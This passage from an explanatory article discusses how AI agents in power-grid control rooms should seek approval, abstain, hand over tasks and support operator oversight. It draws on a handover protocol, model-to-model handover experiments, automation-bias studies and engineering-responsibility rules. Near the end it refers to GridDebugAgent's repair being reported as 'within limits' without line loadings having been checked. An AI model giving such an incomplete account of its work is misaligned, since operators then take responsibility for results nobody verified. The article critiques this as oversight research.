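- It needs an operator's approval to change a set point, switch equipment or send an instruction to a power station.
- It may not loosen a limit or alter the request, even in simulation, without saying so in its report.

An approval should apply to one exact action and expire when conditions change. If an operator agrees at 14:00 to lower two set points, that decision may no longer be sound at 14:20, after another line has tripped.

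*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) proposes an open standard for recording how people and agents share work. A signed approval can include a fingerprint of the document that the person saw, so any later change to the document invalidates the signature. CHAP also has three operating modes. In *shadow* mode the system records an agent's output without delivering it, in *trial* mode a human reviews every result, and in *production* mode the organisation's policy determines what needs review. A grid company could run an agent in shadow mode for months and compare its suggestions with what the operators did.

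### What a handover should contain

A handover should let the operator continue without repeating the agent's work or trusting its conclusions. If GridDebugAgent had stopped after it found the high voltages, a good handover might have read as follows:

- **Original request:** Disconnect line 2-3 and report any voltage violations or overloads.
- **Work done:** The agent disconnected the line in the model and ran one power flow, which converged. It has not checked line loadings, solved the network with the line connected, or tested further outages.
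- **Reason for stopping:** Buses 5 and 7 are at 1.070 and 1.090, above the limit of 1.05. Correcting this would change generator set points, which the request does not authorise. The solver's output is attached.
- **State:** Two saved models are available, one with the line connected and one without it. Both use measurements from 14:00. The agent has changed nothing on the real grid.
- **Suggestion, not yet approved:** Lower two generator set points to 1.05. The agent has not tested this in the model.

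The handover should quote the user's request, because a paraphrase could hide a misreading. The list of checks the agent did not run is just as important, since the operator may otherwise assume the agent covered everything in the request. The suggestion comes last, under its own label, so that the operator sees the evidence first and doesn't mistake a proposal for an action already taken.

CHAP's handovers contain a summary of each task, its status, the next action, anything blocking it and the rules that apply. The recipient has to accept the handover before responsibility moves. Otherwise, an agent in a control room could send a message to an unattended desk and treat the problem as handed over.

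### Reasons to abstain and questions with a default

Under CHAP, an agent that declines to decide must categorise its reason. Shahid and colleagues give the examples of insufficient evidence, a conflict between policies and a limit on the agent's authority. The category can determine who receives the problem. An engineer can supply missing evidence about a line's rating, but a question of authority has to go to someone who has that authority. Recording the reason also lets the operator distinguish a deliberate refusal from a crash or a timeout, which might otherwise look the same.

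For smaller questions that come up during a task, CHAP lets the agent offer a few possible answers, with a deadline and a default that applies if nobody replies. In one example, an agent asks a personnel department whether adoptive parents get the same leave as biological parents. The default is "needs case-by-case", so the question gets more human attention if nobody replies. The example code saves an answer as company policy only if it came from a person, not from the default.

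A default is unsafe if it lets the agent treat silence as permission for something it couldn't have done without asking. Suppose a grid agent asks whether to lower two set points and will go ahead if it hears nothing for five minutes. The operator is most likely to miss the question during an emergency, when the grid model is also most likely to be out of date.

Doing nothing can also be dangerous, because an overloaded line heats up, sags and may touch a tree. If waiting could cause damage, the system should alert a second person when the deadline passes, and take only automatic actions that engineers have approved in advance for that situation. Defaults suit choices that are easy to reverse, such as which of two simulations to run first, but they should not be used to fill in missing facts, such as whether a repair crew is working on a line.

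CHAP is still a draft. Shahid and colleagues have published two working implementations but no evidence yet that the protocol improves decisions.

### What is lost when a task changes hands

In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent should pass on everything it wrote when it hands over a task. They switched models partway through 500 programming tasks, so both parties were language models. The weaker ones were Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, and the stronger ones were Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The receiving model always got the edited files, but they varied how much of the earlier conversation it saw.

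The score is the share of the quality gap between the two models that the combined attempt closed:

(R − R_weak) / (R_strong − R_weak)

where R is the share of tasks solved. A score of 0% means that the pair did no better than the weaker model alone, and 100% means that it did as well as the stronger one.

| What the receiver saw besides the files | Weak to strong: Claude | Weak to strong: GPT | Strong to weak: Claude | Strong to weak: GPT |
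|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 47% | 36% | 50% | 79% |
| Summary by the first model | 60% | 40% | 56% | 72% |
| Nothing | 64% | 84% | 28% | 53% |

The stronger models did better without the weaker model's conversation, perhaps because reading it led them to make the same mistakes. When the stronger Claude model discarded all the earlier work and started again, it solved 79% of the tasks at a total cost of $0.90 per task, compared with 69% and $1.61 when it continued from the full conversation. The weaker models, by contrast, benefited from a stronger model's reasoning.

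The result also depends on where the useful information is stored. In a separate web research test, GPT closed 96% of the gap when the stronger model took over with the full conversation, which contained the evidence collected so far. In the programming tasks, much of the progress was already in the files.

People may not react like language models, so these percentages are not direct evidence about grid operators. They do suggest that a handover should separate facts from the agent's theories about them. It would start with the solver's outputs and the list of failed attempts, with the full log available to anyone who needs it. Ganz and colleagues did not test a handover structured this way.

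### The person who takes over

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate the routine work and leave people the tasks they couldn't automate, which tend to be the hardest. Operators then lose the skills they no longer practise, yet have to step in when something unusual happens. They also have to monitor a system that rarely fails, although people are poor at watching for rare events. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automated systems may need the greatest investment in training operators.

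Wrong suggestions can mislead even experienced professionals. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists breast scans together with a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggested rating was right, but 46% of the time when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 80% to 20%. This is a reason to show an operator the measurements before the agent's proposal, or to ask for the operator's own judgement first when there is time.

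On the afternoon of the 2003 blackout, the alarm software at the Ohio utility FirstEnergy failed, and the operators didn't realise it for more than an hour. They took the absence of alarms as a sign that the grid was healthy. An operator could misread an agent's silence in the same way, so the agent should report regularly that it is running and what it last checked.

Human operators also need time to take over. In a driving simulator, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) found that drivers needed between 2 and 26 seconds to resume control of an automated car when there was no emergency. Understanding a complex process takes much longer. Bainbridge noted that plant operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

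An agent therefore has to hand over while there is still time to act. If the equipment can tolerate a problem for T minutes, and the operator needs u minutes to understand it and a minutes to respond, the agent must escalate within

T − u − a

minutes. Suppose a line can carry an overload for 30 minutes, and the operator needs 15 minutes to understand the problem and 5 to correct it. The agent then has 10 minutes for its own attempts, however promising the next one looks. This limit applies in addition to the comparison of costs that determines whether escalation is worthwhile at all. A clear handover reduces u and so gives the agent more time to try.

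None of the papers on these grid agents reports a trial with working operators, so nobody knows how long u would be in practice or how often operators would catch an agent's mistakes.

### Who answers for the calculation

Existing rules place responsibility on people and companies, whatever software they use. In the United States, engineers may generally seal a design only if they prepared it or kept *responsible charge* of it, meaning real control over the technical decisions. The ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers, a professional association that doesn't license engineers, applied this idea to AI in Case 24-02. An engineer had used an AI tool to draft design documents that lacked required safety features, and had reviewed them only superficially. The board found that the engineer had failed to keep responsible charge, though it didn't object to the use of the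 tool.

The standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation require companies that run transmission grids to act to keep them reliable and to staff their control desks with certified operators. An agent can't hold that certificate, and a company keeps its duty even when it uses a software supplier's calculation. The European Union's AI Act classes AI safety components in the electricity supply as high-risk. Once the Act's requirements for high-risk systems apply, the people who oversee these systems must be able to override or stop them, and must be made aware of the tendency to rely too much on their output.

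A signature alone doesn't show that anyone exercised this control. Shahid and colleagues acknowledge that CHAP can't detect when a person approves something without reading it, and they leave organisations and regulators to judge whether its records are sufficient. An operator who signed off GridDebugAgent's repair as "within limits" would be taking responsibility for line loadings that neither the agent nor the operator had checked.
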